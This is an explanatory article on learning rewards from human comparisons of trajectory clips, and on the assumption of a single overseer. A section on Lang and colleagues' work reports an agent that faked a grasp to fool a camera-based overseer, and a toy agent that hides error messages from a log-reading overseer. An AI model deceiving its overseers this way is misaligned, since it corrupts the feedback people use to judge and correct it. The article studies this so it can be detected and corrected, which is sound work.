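# Reward predictors trained on comparisons of trajectory segments, and the assumption of a single human overseer

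## Learning a task's goal from a person's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People look at two samples of the machine's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. A neural network learns to predict their choices, and the machine then trains to score well on that network's output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for simulated robots and Atari video games, and developers have since used the same method on language models. The paper's mathematical model has a single judge, but paid contractors supplied the judgements for most of the tasks, sometimes several contractors to a single training run.

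### The terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it receives an observation from its environment and sends back an action. A simple example is the Hopper, a simulated robot that many researchers use as a test. The *Hopper* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement learning environments, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and one foot. The observation consists of eleven numbers, including the height of the torso, the angles of the joints and the speeds at which they turn. The action is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the three hinges.

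Ordinarily the environment also returns a reward, a single number for each step. The Hopper's built-in reward is its forward speed plus a fixed bonus for staying upright, minus a small penalty for large torques. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Researchers usually discount later rewards, making the return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ a little below 1. Christiano and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ for their robots, so a reward about 138 steps away counts half as much as one now.

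The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts. Running the policy in an environment produces a trajectory, the sequence of the agent's observations and actions. A segment, or clip, is a short stretch of a trajectory. A segment of $k$ steps is written $\sigma$, where each step $t$ pairs an observation $o_t$ with the action $a_t$ the agent took in response. In the 2017 experiments, each segment was one or two seconds of video.

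### Why learn a reward and not write one

An agent pursues whatever its reward measures, so its designers have to get the reward right, which is difficult for many tasks. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, whose reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) describe a medical simulation whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60, an arbitrary value, because some number was required. They add that in robot soccer everyone agrees a corner is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but nobody can say by how much.

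The backflip is the best-known illustration. The Hopper's built-in reward is useless for it, because it favours forward motion, and by default the episode ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). The authors therefore wrote a reward of their own, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the research, prints as code:

$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

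Gymnasium's list of observations shows what the terms mean. "Backroll" is how fast the torso turns backwards, "height" is the torso's height, and "backslide" is backward horizontal speed. "Vel_act" multiplies the torque at each hinge by that hinge's turning speed and adds the three results, so it is large when the motors push the joints the way they are already going. Someone had to choose the three coefficients, and multiplication over addition for the rotation term. The formula contains nothing about landing on the foot.

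Writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours. The simulated robot did learn to flip from it, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip the same robot learned from about 900 comparisons. Those comparisons took less than an hour of one evaluator's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. This evidence is anecdotal, since it rests on one pair of animations, and the method's inventors both supplied the comparisons and judged the elegance of the results. It does show that people who knew the simulator well found it quicker to recognise a good flip than to define one.

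Two other methods avoid the need for a reward formula, but neither suits this case. A person can demonstrate the task, and the agent can copy the actions or infer a reward from them (inverse reinforcement learning), but few people could steer a one-legged body through a somersault by setting three torques. A person can also watch the agent and give it rewards as it acts, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is far too much for a person to supervise. A learned reward predictor supplies a reward at every step, while people judge less than 1% of what the agent does.

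### Earlier work on preferences

The idea was several years old by 2017. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) started from swarm robotics, where a designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what to reward in any single robot. The robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and an algorithm uses the rankings to estimate how good a policy is. The robot then uses that estimate to search for its next candidate. In a maze experiment, the expert was a program that favoured whichever run came closer to the goal or got there sooner. The robot reached the target after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that put each choice to the expert without a learned estimate.

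In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) then had the algorithm pick the demonstrations it expected to gain most from. They tested it on two small problems, a car that must rock its way out of a valley and a simulated cancer treatment, again with a program in the expert's place. The algorithm matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings. The expert still had to rank whole trajectories, though both papers close by noting that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of one.

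In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli did ask about fragments in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Each query showed two runs, as short as ten steps, that began from the same state, which requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Their expert, too, was a program, and it chose the run that looked more like the behavior of a hidden target policy.

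In their theoretical work, Fürnkranz and colleagues pointed out that a numerical reward puts all trajectories in a single order from worst to best, but people's preferences may not form such an order. For example, one course of treatment can do better than another on one medical goal and worse on a different one. Their framework therefore lets two trajectories be incomparable. Their experiments took preferences from simulated runs, not from people.

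*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), sorts these precursors by what they learned: a policy directly (Wilson's group), a model of preferences (Fürnkranz's group) or a reward function. Christiano and colleagues learned a reward function. They took their overall scheme from Akrour's group and their style of question from Wilson's, and changed three things.

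"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used clips where Akrour's group had used whole trajectories, and allowed the two clips in a pair to begin from different states. With clips, it collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group in less than ten times the human time.

Christiano and colleagues replaced simple linear models with deep networks, which could work directly from the screen images of a video game. Wilson's group had built its features by hand, while Akrour's group had used a clustering algorithm to extract them from the robot's sensor log, although Christiano and colleagues describe Akrour's features as hand-coded too.

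Real people with no expertise in the method made the comparisons. Other researchers had already trained agents on live human approval, but on much simpler tasks.

### The loop in outline

The system has two networks, a policy and a reward predictor $\hat r$ that maps an observation and an action to a number. Three processes update them.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it so as to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
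2. A program cuts pairs of segments out of those trajectories and sends them to a person as video clips. The person says which is better.
3. A supervised-learning step refits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

The policy trains on the predictor's current output while new trajectories supply clips and new judgements update the predictor. The agent's reward therefore keeps changing, which limits the choice of training algorithm, but the person can judge the agent's current behaviour. Early clips of the Hopper robot show it acting at random, so the person can compare attempts at a flip only once they appear in later clips. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's account of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) stress that the person can spot and correct bad behaviour as it appears. When the feedback stopped early in training, an agent playing Pong settled into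 hitting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

The same account describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour. The agent therefore learns about the goal only through $\hat r$, so it matters a good deal whose preferences $\hat r$ represents.

### One overseer

Christiano and colleagues "assume that there is a human overseer who can express preferences between" trajectory segments, whereas a textbook would have the environment supply a reward. They make several assumptions in that phrase and the formulas that follow it.

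One reward function lies behind the choices. In their definition, a reward function $r$ generates a person's preferences if

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad\text{whenever}\quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t),$$

where $\succ$ means "preferred to". Whether people really add up reward over a clip is a question of its own. What matters here is that the same $r$ applies to every pair, and that it ranks every pair. There is no room for the incomparable trajectories of Fürnkranz and colleagues. An annotator could answer "can't tell", but the system then left that comparison out of its data.

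The function also stays the same over time. Its inputs are an observation and an action, not the time, so an answer from the fifth hour of labelling is evidence about the same $r$ as an answer from the first. The Atari runs used only the latest 3,000 labels for training, but this was because the clips had changed as the agent improved, not because the judges were expected to change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions this stability. It treats the rater's condition, including what the rater has just seen, time on task and breaks, as a possible influence on the label. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

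A single formula gives the probability that the overseer makes a mistake, based on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. The formula also assumes a 10% chance that the overseer answers at random. It does not account for some judges being more careful than others.

Finally, the method assumes that every label comes from the same source. Each database entry records two segments and a judgement, but not who made the judgement, so the reward predictor is fitted the same way whether 900 judgements came from one person or one each from 900 people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this the assumption of homogeneous feedback. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) calls it the "single-teacher assumption", meaning that all feedback comes from one canonical teacher with fixed noise properties.

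According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the RLHF pipeline assumes that each person has a preference about the response, that the labelling task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when people disagree. The first two assumptions can fail even with a single annotator.

For the backflip, the assumption of a single human overseer is almost literally true. According to OpenAI, one evaluator who knew what a good flip should look like spent less than an hour comparing clips. But that person's standard might have risen after a few hundred flips, which would break the assumption even with only one evaluator.

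In the benchmark tasks, however, the overseer was often a group. Christiano and colleagues give "inconsistency between different contractors labeling the same run" as one possible reason human labels sometimes did worse than simulated ones on Atari. To help prevent such inconsistency, they instructed contractors judging the Hopper to look first at whether the robot's centre moved to the right, and to use its height only as a tiebreaker. Rules like these push a group towards a single reward function, and they are easy to write when the task already has a score.

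Comparisons often come from a group because one person can rarely supply enough labels. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, note that reward learning typically assumes one teacher while real systems often query several, and *The Expertise Problem* (2022) points out that teachers vary in how well they can evaluate what they see. Annotators who differ only in this way share a goal, but some recognise it more reliably than others. Annotators may also want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose, though neither is mistaken. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* cites work that assumed a single teacher even though annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. Either careless labelling or a real difference in what people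 wanted could produce that much disagreement.

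## Choosing the clips and asking for a judgement

Each label depends on which two clips the annotator sees and what instructions they receive. The designers of the 2017 system made decisions about both, which shaped the labels before any annotator's own taste or carelessness had an effect.

### One query from start to finish

Suppose the Hopper is partway through training and the annotator's queue has room for ten questions. A program draws a hundred pairs of clips at random from the recorded trajectories, following Christiano and colleagues, who drew ten times as many candidates as they planned to show. Three copies of one reward-predictor network, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers so far, then predict which clip in each pair the annotator will prefer. The annotator gets the ten pairs on which the predictions vary most.

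*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures that variation as the variance of the predictors' votes, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction that favours the first clip. With three predictors, the variance is 0 when they all agree and 2/9 when they split two to one, so it can identify contested pairs but can't rank them. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, uses the variance of the predicted probabilities, which can rank contested pairs because predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 vary more than 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The description in the 2017 paper fits either version.

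The annotator watches the two clips and presses an arrow key. The resulting database entry is a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\mu$ divides one unit of preference between the clips.

| Answer | Key | $\mu(1)$ | $\mu(2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | left | 1 | 0 |
| Second clip is better | right | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | up | ½ | ½ |
| Can't tell | down | no entry | no entry |

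A tie pulls the two clips' predicted totals together. An answer of "can't tell" gives the predictors nothing to learn from, so they may keep disagreeing about similar pairs, and the program may keep offering them. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later system for robot arms, stores an incomparable pair as ½ and ½. This keeps the data point but treats confusion as a judgement that the clips are equally good.

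Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds over the average query, so the 700 comparisons for a robot task took between 35 minutes and an hour. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the same kind of comparisons with recordings of expert play. They budgeted for 750 labels an hour, or just under 5 seconds each. At that rate, their full set of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours.

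### When to ask

Labels are most useful early, when the predictor knows nothing, but the behaviour worth asking about often appears late. Christiano and colleagues compromised by front-loading the questions and then tapering them off. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons (175 of 700) came from a policy with random weights, before any training. After $T$ steps of training, the rate of labelling was proportional to

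$$\frac{2\times10^6}{T + 2\times10^6},$$

so it had halved after two million steps and fallen to a quarter after six million. The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons from an untrained policy, out of 5,500, and used five million in place of two million. Ibarz and colleagues kept the Atari schedule. By the end of their 50-million-step runs, questions were arriving at one eleventh of the initial rate.

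The contractors answered in bursts rather than at a rate set by a formula. Christiano and colleagues attribute the Hopper's irregular learning curve to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. The answers in a burst all concern what the agent is doing at the time, so the predictor gets many comparisons for a narrow range of behaviour and few for the rest.

Asking for comparisons throughout training matters more than tapering the rate of requests. When the experimenters collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the true reward. The endless Pong rallies described earlier were one result.

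### How long a clip should be

Robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.

Christiano and colleagues chose those lengths based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was going on. With longer ones, the time grew roughly in line with the length of the clip. They tried to use the shortest clip for which that held, so that annotators didn't have to work out a new situation just to judge a few frames.

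Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. An annotator who sees 60 steps still gives only one answer, which doesn't show which steps determined it. A second's worth of frames adds context and lets more happen, but beyond some length, extra frames add viewing time without making the answer more informative. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure yields a few hundred bits per hour of human time.

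The 2017 team also tested the other extreme by cutting the robot clips to a single step. Performance changed a great deal, and they judged that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The overseer in this test was a program that read the true reward, so the loss came from how little information one step gives about the reward, not from human difficulty with still images. On the Atari games, the team found that longer clips were often easier for people to compare than single frames. They suspected that short clips of Q*bert were confusing enough to explain why the agent never got past the first level when trained on human labels.

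### What the annotators were told

The instructions in the paper's appendix begin with a request to pick the clip "in which better things happen". A guide to each task then defines most of what "better" means, which leaves less to the evaluator's own judgement. The Ant, a four-legged robot, should first of all be upright. Failing that, its centre should be as high as possible, and speed to the right only breaks ties. For the Reacher, an arm that must touch a target, the guide also covers how to combine performance over time. Being close to the target for half the clip and far away for the other half counts as worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.

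The Atari contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. Their guide sorts events into good, bad and "very bad". In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships is good and getting shot is very bad. Under a separate entry for the driving game Enduro, the agent should stay level with the other cars rather than pass them, so contractors should reject a clip they would have preferred under the ordinary instructions.

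In the benchmark tasks, the experimenters had already written the goal down in words. The contractors watched the clips and decided whatever the guide left open, such as how close two robots must be to count as "roughly tied", or how many enemy ships make up for being hit once. Any agreement among contractors on these tasks is therefore little evidence of how much they would have agreed without the guide.

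Even so, people brought in their own goals. Ibarz and colleagues compared the rewards learned from their contractors' labels with the games' actual scores. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The contractors also made ordinary mistakes in 5% to 10% of the labels.

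In every task, annotators must "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They should ignore how the agent got into its situation, how many lives it has left and which level it has reached. If the agent is already dead when the clip begins, they should treat that as average play, but if a frame might show it dying, the clip is definitely bad. The rule fits the mathematical model, in which each choice depends on the rewards earned inside the clip. If a Pong clip ends just before the paddle misses the ball, annotators should not penalize it for the miss, although they can see it coming and may not manage to ignore it.

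### Does it pay to choose the clips?

Choosing pairs of clips on which the predictors disagree is meant to save human time, but the original experiments give little evidence that it does. Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with random selection, using a simulated overseer, and found that the rule made performance worse on some tasks. They called it a crude approximation and wrote that the system would ideally estimate how useful an answer would be before asking for it. Ibarz and colleagues also tried using an ensemble of predictors to choose clips. It did no better than uniform sampling and slowed the updates of the reward predictor, so they used a single predictor and random clips instead.

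Not everybody has found this. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses disagreement in all its experiments, on the grounds that it reliably gave the best policies among the schemes in *B-Pref*. Another of those schemes, entropy, picks the pairs on which a single predictor is closest to fifty-fifty. If two clips are nearly identical, all three predictors will output 0.5, so disagreement is zero while entropy is at its maximum, even though the annotator would probably answer "tie". *B-Pref* also includes coverage, which spreads the questions over different kinds of behaviour.

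*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) offers a reason why choosing pairs by disagreement can fail. The pairs that the predictors disagree on typically show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so the answers improve the reward in places the agent doesn't visit. The paper proposes asking about recent clips instead. This produced a significant gain in its own demonstration, but the gain has not been reproduced everywhere. When Ni and colleagues ran a system built on the idea on six robot-arm tasks, it succeeded 53% of the time on average, no better than PEBBLE, an older method. The system's success rate ranged from 90% on locking a door to 26% on closing a window.

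Ni and colleagues object instead that uncertain pairs can be hard for a person to judge. A clip in which the arm barely moves may score as highly uncertain but give the annotator no basis for choosing. Their rule selects clips with plenty of movement, in clearly different directions. Adding this rule and a new exploration bonus to PEBBLE raised average success from 53% to 86% in simulations. But the teacher in those simulations was a script that compared true rewards, for which every pair was equally easy. The gain therefore can't have come from making the comparisons easier for people, which was the reason for the rule.

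*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ranks pairs from the agent's whole stored experience, where earlier methods ranked a random batch. It also favours clips that the predictors rate highly, not only ones they are unsure about. On the harder robot-arm tasks, this beat choosing pairs by disagreement or by entropy. Entropy had a success rate of only 0.1% at opening a door. Across ten tasks, success averaged over training was 76.1% for the full system and 69.3% without its selection rule. Success fell on all ten tasks without the rule, but more than a third of the total drop came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where the results were noisy. The overseer was simulated here as well.

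Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) saw much less benefit in *LEMUR*. Their agent explores widely before any questioning begins, and choosing clips uniformly at random from that varied experience worked nearly as well as choosing them by entropy. This suggests that clever selection partly makes up for a narrow stock of clips.

Other recent work again chooses queries by how informative their answers would be. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose whole batches of pairs, with mathematical guarantees, and a batch can go to several annotators at once. *CRED* (2026) chooses the environment as well as the two trajectories, since the same path over different terrain can reveal a different preference. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) picks the query whose answer should reveal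 the most about the reward. It also models the person's attention by giving each feature of a clip its own weight for each query, where a weight of zero means that the person ignores the feature when answering.

A good selection rule can help, at least in simulations with robot arms. The simulations don't include a human who gets confused or a second human who disagrees with the first. Disagreement between humans could be a problem for the 2017 rule. If annotators split evenly over some kind of pair, predictors fitted to different samples of their answers will land on either side of 0.5 more or less by chance. The predictors' votes then stay split however many labels come in, and the program uses more queries on a disagreement that more labels can't resolve.

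### What the overseer cannot see

The built-in rewards for the robot tasks penalise large torques. Someone watching a video sees the limbs move but not the forces behind the movement, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties before running the experiments. This was a reasonable way to make the test fair, but it means the benchmark scores only cover goals that a video can convey. An overseer who cared about wear on the motors could not have taught that preference by comparing clips.

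The pendulum task has a more obvious version of this problem, because the pendulum sometimes leaves the screen. The instructions tell annotators to prefer a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen to one they can't see. This is sensible, but it rewards staying in view as well as staying up.

In 2017, OpenAI reported the best-known case of video misleading evaluators. An agent was supposed to grasp an object with a robot hand, but it learned to hold the hand in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The team added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which solved this particular problem.

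Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general. Let $\vec s$ be what really happened, $G(\vec s)$ its true return and $\vec o$ what the overseer saw. The overseer forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$ about what happened and values the video at its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s).$$

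The probability that the overseer prefers one video to another is then a logistic function of the rationality parameter $\beta$ times the difference between the videos' values. An algorithm that assumes the overseer saw everything recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, and trains the policy on it.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 1 and anything else 0, and that a hand placed in front of the object looks the same on video as a real grasp. If the overseer is 80% sure that the video shows a grasp, both events earn 0.8. A real attempt that succeeds half the time and visibly fails otherwise earns 0.4 on average, while placing the hand in front of the object earns 0.8 every time. Training will therefore favour the fake, even if the agent has no notion of fooling anyone. The white lines worked because they made the two events look different.

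Lang and colleagues prove that a policy which is best by $G_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $G$ must fail in at least one of two ways, provided that what happened fully determines what the overseer sees. Such a policy looks better than a truly optimal policy that is not best by $G_{\text{obs}}$, but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. The overseer must therefore overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less. They call the second case overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make its good work visible. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

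One test of this used a toy problem in which an agent installs software and the overseer reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the overseer isn't suspicious enough of a silent log, hiding the errors becomes the best policy. In the simulations, this switch happened at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

Modelling the overseer's beliefs and correcting for them can help, but some information never reaches the labels. In four simulated settings where the standard method always missed the best policy, the corrected method found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the robot-hand example, the answers determine only the weighted sum $0.8\,G(\text{grasp}) + 0.2\,G(\text{fake})$. This sum is 0.8 if $G(\text{grasp}) = 1$ and $G(\text{fake}) = 0$, but also if $G(\text{grasp}) = 0$ and $G(\text{fake}) = 4$, in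 which case the agent should fake every time. No number of comparisons between those videos can distinguish these cases, even if the overseer's beliefs are known perfectly.

Later work has tried to address this problem. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, drop the unrealistic assumption that people assign probabilities to entire histories. They assume instead that people form beliefs about a limited set of features, such as whether the ball was grasped. They suggest using large pretrained models to represent those beliefs, but haven't yet tried it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking for feedback after evaluators have experienced the outcome, when they have less to guess. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, argue that belief models specified by hand don't carry over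 to open-ended tasks, and train a second model to inspect everything the agent did.

Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with a fixed reward function, but note that people's beliefs can differ. Two annotators may both want the ball grasped, but if only one notices the gap between the hand and the ball, they will give opposite answers to the same pair of clips. The database will record this conflict exactly as if they had wanted different things.

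## Fitting the reward predictor to the judgements

The database of judgements contains pairs of clips and people's answers, but no rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat the reward as a hidden quantity that affects how likely each answer is, and look for the reward that makes the recorded answers most likely. They link rewards to answers with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

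### From two totals to a probability

The reward predictor gives each step of a clip a number. The sum of those numbers is the clip's predicted partial return:

$$\hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry model turns each total into a positive strength, $e^{\hat R_i}$, and makes a clip's chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R_1-\hat R_2)}}.$$

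Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{\hat R_1}$ gives the second form, the logistic function of the gap between the totals. Suppose the totals are 1.0 and 0.5. The strengths are then 2.718 and 1.649, so the first clip wins with probability 2.718/4.367, or 0.622. Totals of 101.0 and 100.5 give the same probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

Elo ratings in chess work the same way. The difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one will beat the other, and a difference of 1 in predicted reward corresponds to about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

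The sum counts every step of the clip equally, although the policy discounts later rewards. Christiano and colleagues note that this assumes the annotator doesn't care when things happen within a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that regret describes people's choices between clips better than summed reward does.

### The loss

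Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over the database. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the first clip wins. Each comparison then adds

$$\ell = -\mu(1)\log p-\mu(2)\log(1-p),$$

where $\mu$ is the recorded label. For a clear choice, only one term remains, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual answer. In the example above, the loss is 0.474 if the annotator picks the first clip and 0.974 if they pick the second. A tie puts half the weight on each term, which gives 0.724. The loss for a tie can't fall below $\log 2$, or 0.693, which it reaches when the two totals are equal.

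The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $p-\mu(1)$, the predicted probability minus the label. In the example, choosing the first clip therefore pushes the gap up with a force of 0.378, and choosing the second pushes it down with a force of 0.622. Every step in a clip gets the same push because all steps have equal weight in the total. A single answer therefore can't show which moment decided it, and the network can learn this only because similar moments recur in other clips. A fall that appears in many losing clips is pushed down repeatedly, while an uneventful step beside it also appears in winning clips and ends up near the middle.

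*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that if the reward were a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting it would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two clips' features. The 2017 system used a neural network instead. For the robots, the network had two hidden layers of 64 units. For Atari, it had four convolutional layers and took the last four screen images as input.

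A predictor with a high loss can still give a good reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared their predictors' losses with the minimum possible given the share of ties in the labels. On several games the loss stayed close to this minimum, but on the driving game Enduro it was more than four times as high. Enduro awards points continuously, so the simulated overseer often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a one-point difference. The network didn't learn those distinctions, but it did learn that crashes are bad, and the agent played well.

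### Allowing for random answers

Under the plain formula, an annotator almost never makes a mistake when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, they should pick the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real annotators press the wrong key or look away more often than that, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the answer is a coin flip. Ibarz and colleagues write this as

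$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05,$$

and use $\hat P_e$ in place of $\hat P$ in the loss. The probability of 0.622 becomes 0.610, which hardly matters. At the extremes, the change is much larger, because no prediction can now go below 5% or above 95%.

Suppose the gap is 10 and the annotator picks the clip with the lower total. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of 0.000045 and a loss of 10.0. With the random-answer term, the probability is 0.05004 and the loss is 3.0.

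The slope of the loss matters more than its value because the slope determines how much a label changes the network. Under the plain formula, the slope for a wrong label is close to 1 however large the gap is, so one accidental answer can lower the reward for behaviour that many other answers support. With the random-answer term, the slope peaks at about 0.63 when the gap is 1.5, then falls. At a gap of 10 it is 0.0008, roughly 1,200 times smaller than under the plain formula, so the fit attributes the label to a random answer and barely changes the rewards.

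This protection has a drawback, because the formula treats a disagreement between the annotator and the network the same way whichever of them is wrong. If the network wrongly predicts with high confidence that one kind of clip is far better, the first correct answers to the contrary will hardly change its predictions either.

Researchers who study perception have the same problem with answers given without attending to the stimulus, which they call lapses. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that lapses can't be identified individually, but that they lower the ceiling on performance by half the lapse rate. At a 5% lapse rate, accuracy levels off at 97.5%, just as the 10% term caps predictions at 95%. Ignoring lapses can badly distort estimates of how quickly accuracy improves as the task gets easier. One way to measure lapses is to mix in "catch trials" that anyone paying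 attention would get right. An RLHF team could include pairs of clips where the answer is obvious, and measure the lapse rate instead of assuming it is 10%.

Including a constant chance of a random answer made no difference on the one set of human labels where researchers have tested it. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 human comparisons of short routes through a grid world and tested how well different formulas predicted answers held back from the fit. The summed-reward formula had an average loss of 0.620 with or without the constant chance, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 69% confident in every prediction would also score about 0.620. The fitted model was therefore probably seldom confident enough for the constant chance to matter, so this result is little evidence of how it would affect a network that predicts large gaps in summed reward.

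### Keeping the network from memorising

The Hopper's reward network has about 5,200 parameters. A benchmark run supplied 700 labels, each carrying at most one bit of information, ignoring ties. The network could easily memorise these labels, including the mistaken ones, and predict meaningless rewards for clips it hadn't seen. Training also reuses the labels many times. Ibarz and colleagues drew 100,000 labelled pairs after each of 500 rounds of training, from a collection that never exceeded 6,800 unless they added automatic labels. Several additions to the basic method guard against overfitting.

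The researchers train an ensemble of three predictors, which they also use in choosing the clips. Each predictor has its own training set, drawn at random with replacement from the database and the same size as it, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The researchers normalise each predictor's output separately, so that none dominates merely because its numbers are larger, and average the results to get $\hat r$.

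They also hold out $1/e$ of the data, about 37%, as a validation set for each predictor. Drawing with replacement leaves out this share on average. For a robot with 700 labels, each predictor is therefore tested on about 258 labels it wasn't trained on.

Christiano and colleagues use the validation set to adjust the regularisation during training. The regularisation is a penalty on the squares of the network's weights, which discourages complex fits. The network memorises the training data if the penalty is too weak and can't learn if it is too strong, so they aim for a validation loss 10% to 50% above the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues increase the penalty when the validation loss is above that range and reduce it when the loss is below. Adjusting the penalty is useful when the database keeps growing, because a penalty that is right for 500 labels may be too strong for 5,000.

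Training for some tasks also included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the screen images and applied a small penalty to the square of each predicted reward, which pulls the predictions towards zero.

Finally, the researchers rescale the predictor's output to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues, who repeat this every 100,000 steps, chose 0.05 by experiment because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of its rewards. On Atari, the 2017 team also trained the predictor for 200 passes over the initial labels before the agent began to learn, since an agent that learns from an untrained predictor may permanently learn bad behaviour.

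### Removing the additions one at a time

Christiano and colleagues tested several of these choices by removing them. They used a simulated overseer to supply the answers, and averaged the results over five runs for each robot task and three for each Atari game.

These tests give little support for the ensemble. When the team removed it, they also had to choose clips at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one predictor, so the test changed two things at once. The team plotted the results but didn't discuss them. Ibarz and colleagues' agents learned most of the games with a single predictor.

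The regularisation test removed the weight penalty but kept dropout, so it measured how much the penalty adds when dropout is already in use. The paper again shows the curves without comment. None of the tests removed the random-answer term, although the paper reports that it helped in early experiments.

The most informative test replaced comparisons with scores. The simulated overseer gave the network the true total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though a score contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the scale of the rewards varies widely, which makes the totals hard to predict, and comparisons smooth out most of that variation.

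On Atari, neither method was consistently better. The team had clipped the game rewards, so the network mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative, and scale was no longer a problem.

They used comparisons mainly because they had found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. The ablation doesn't test this, since a program supplied both the comparisons and the scores. But it does show that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores are perfect.

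### What comparisons leave undetermined

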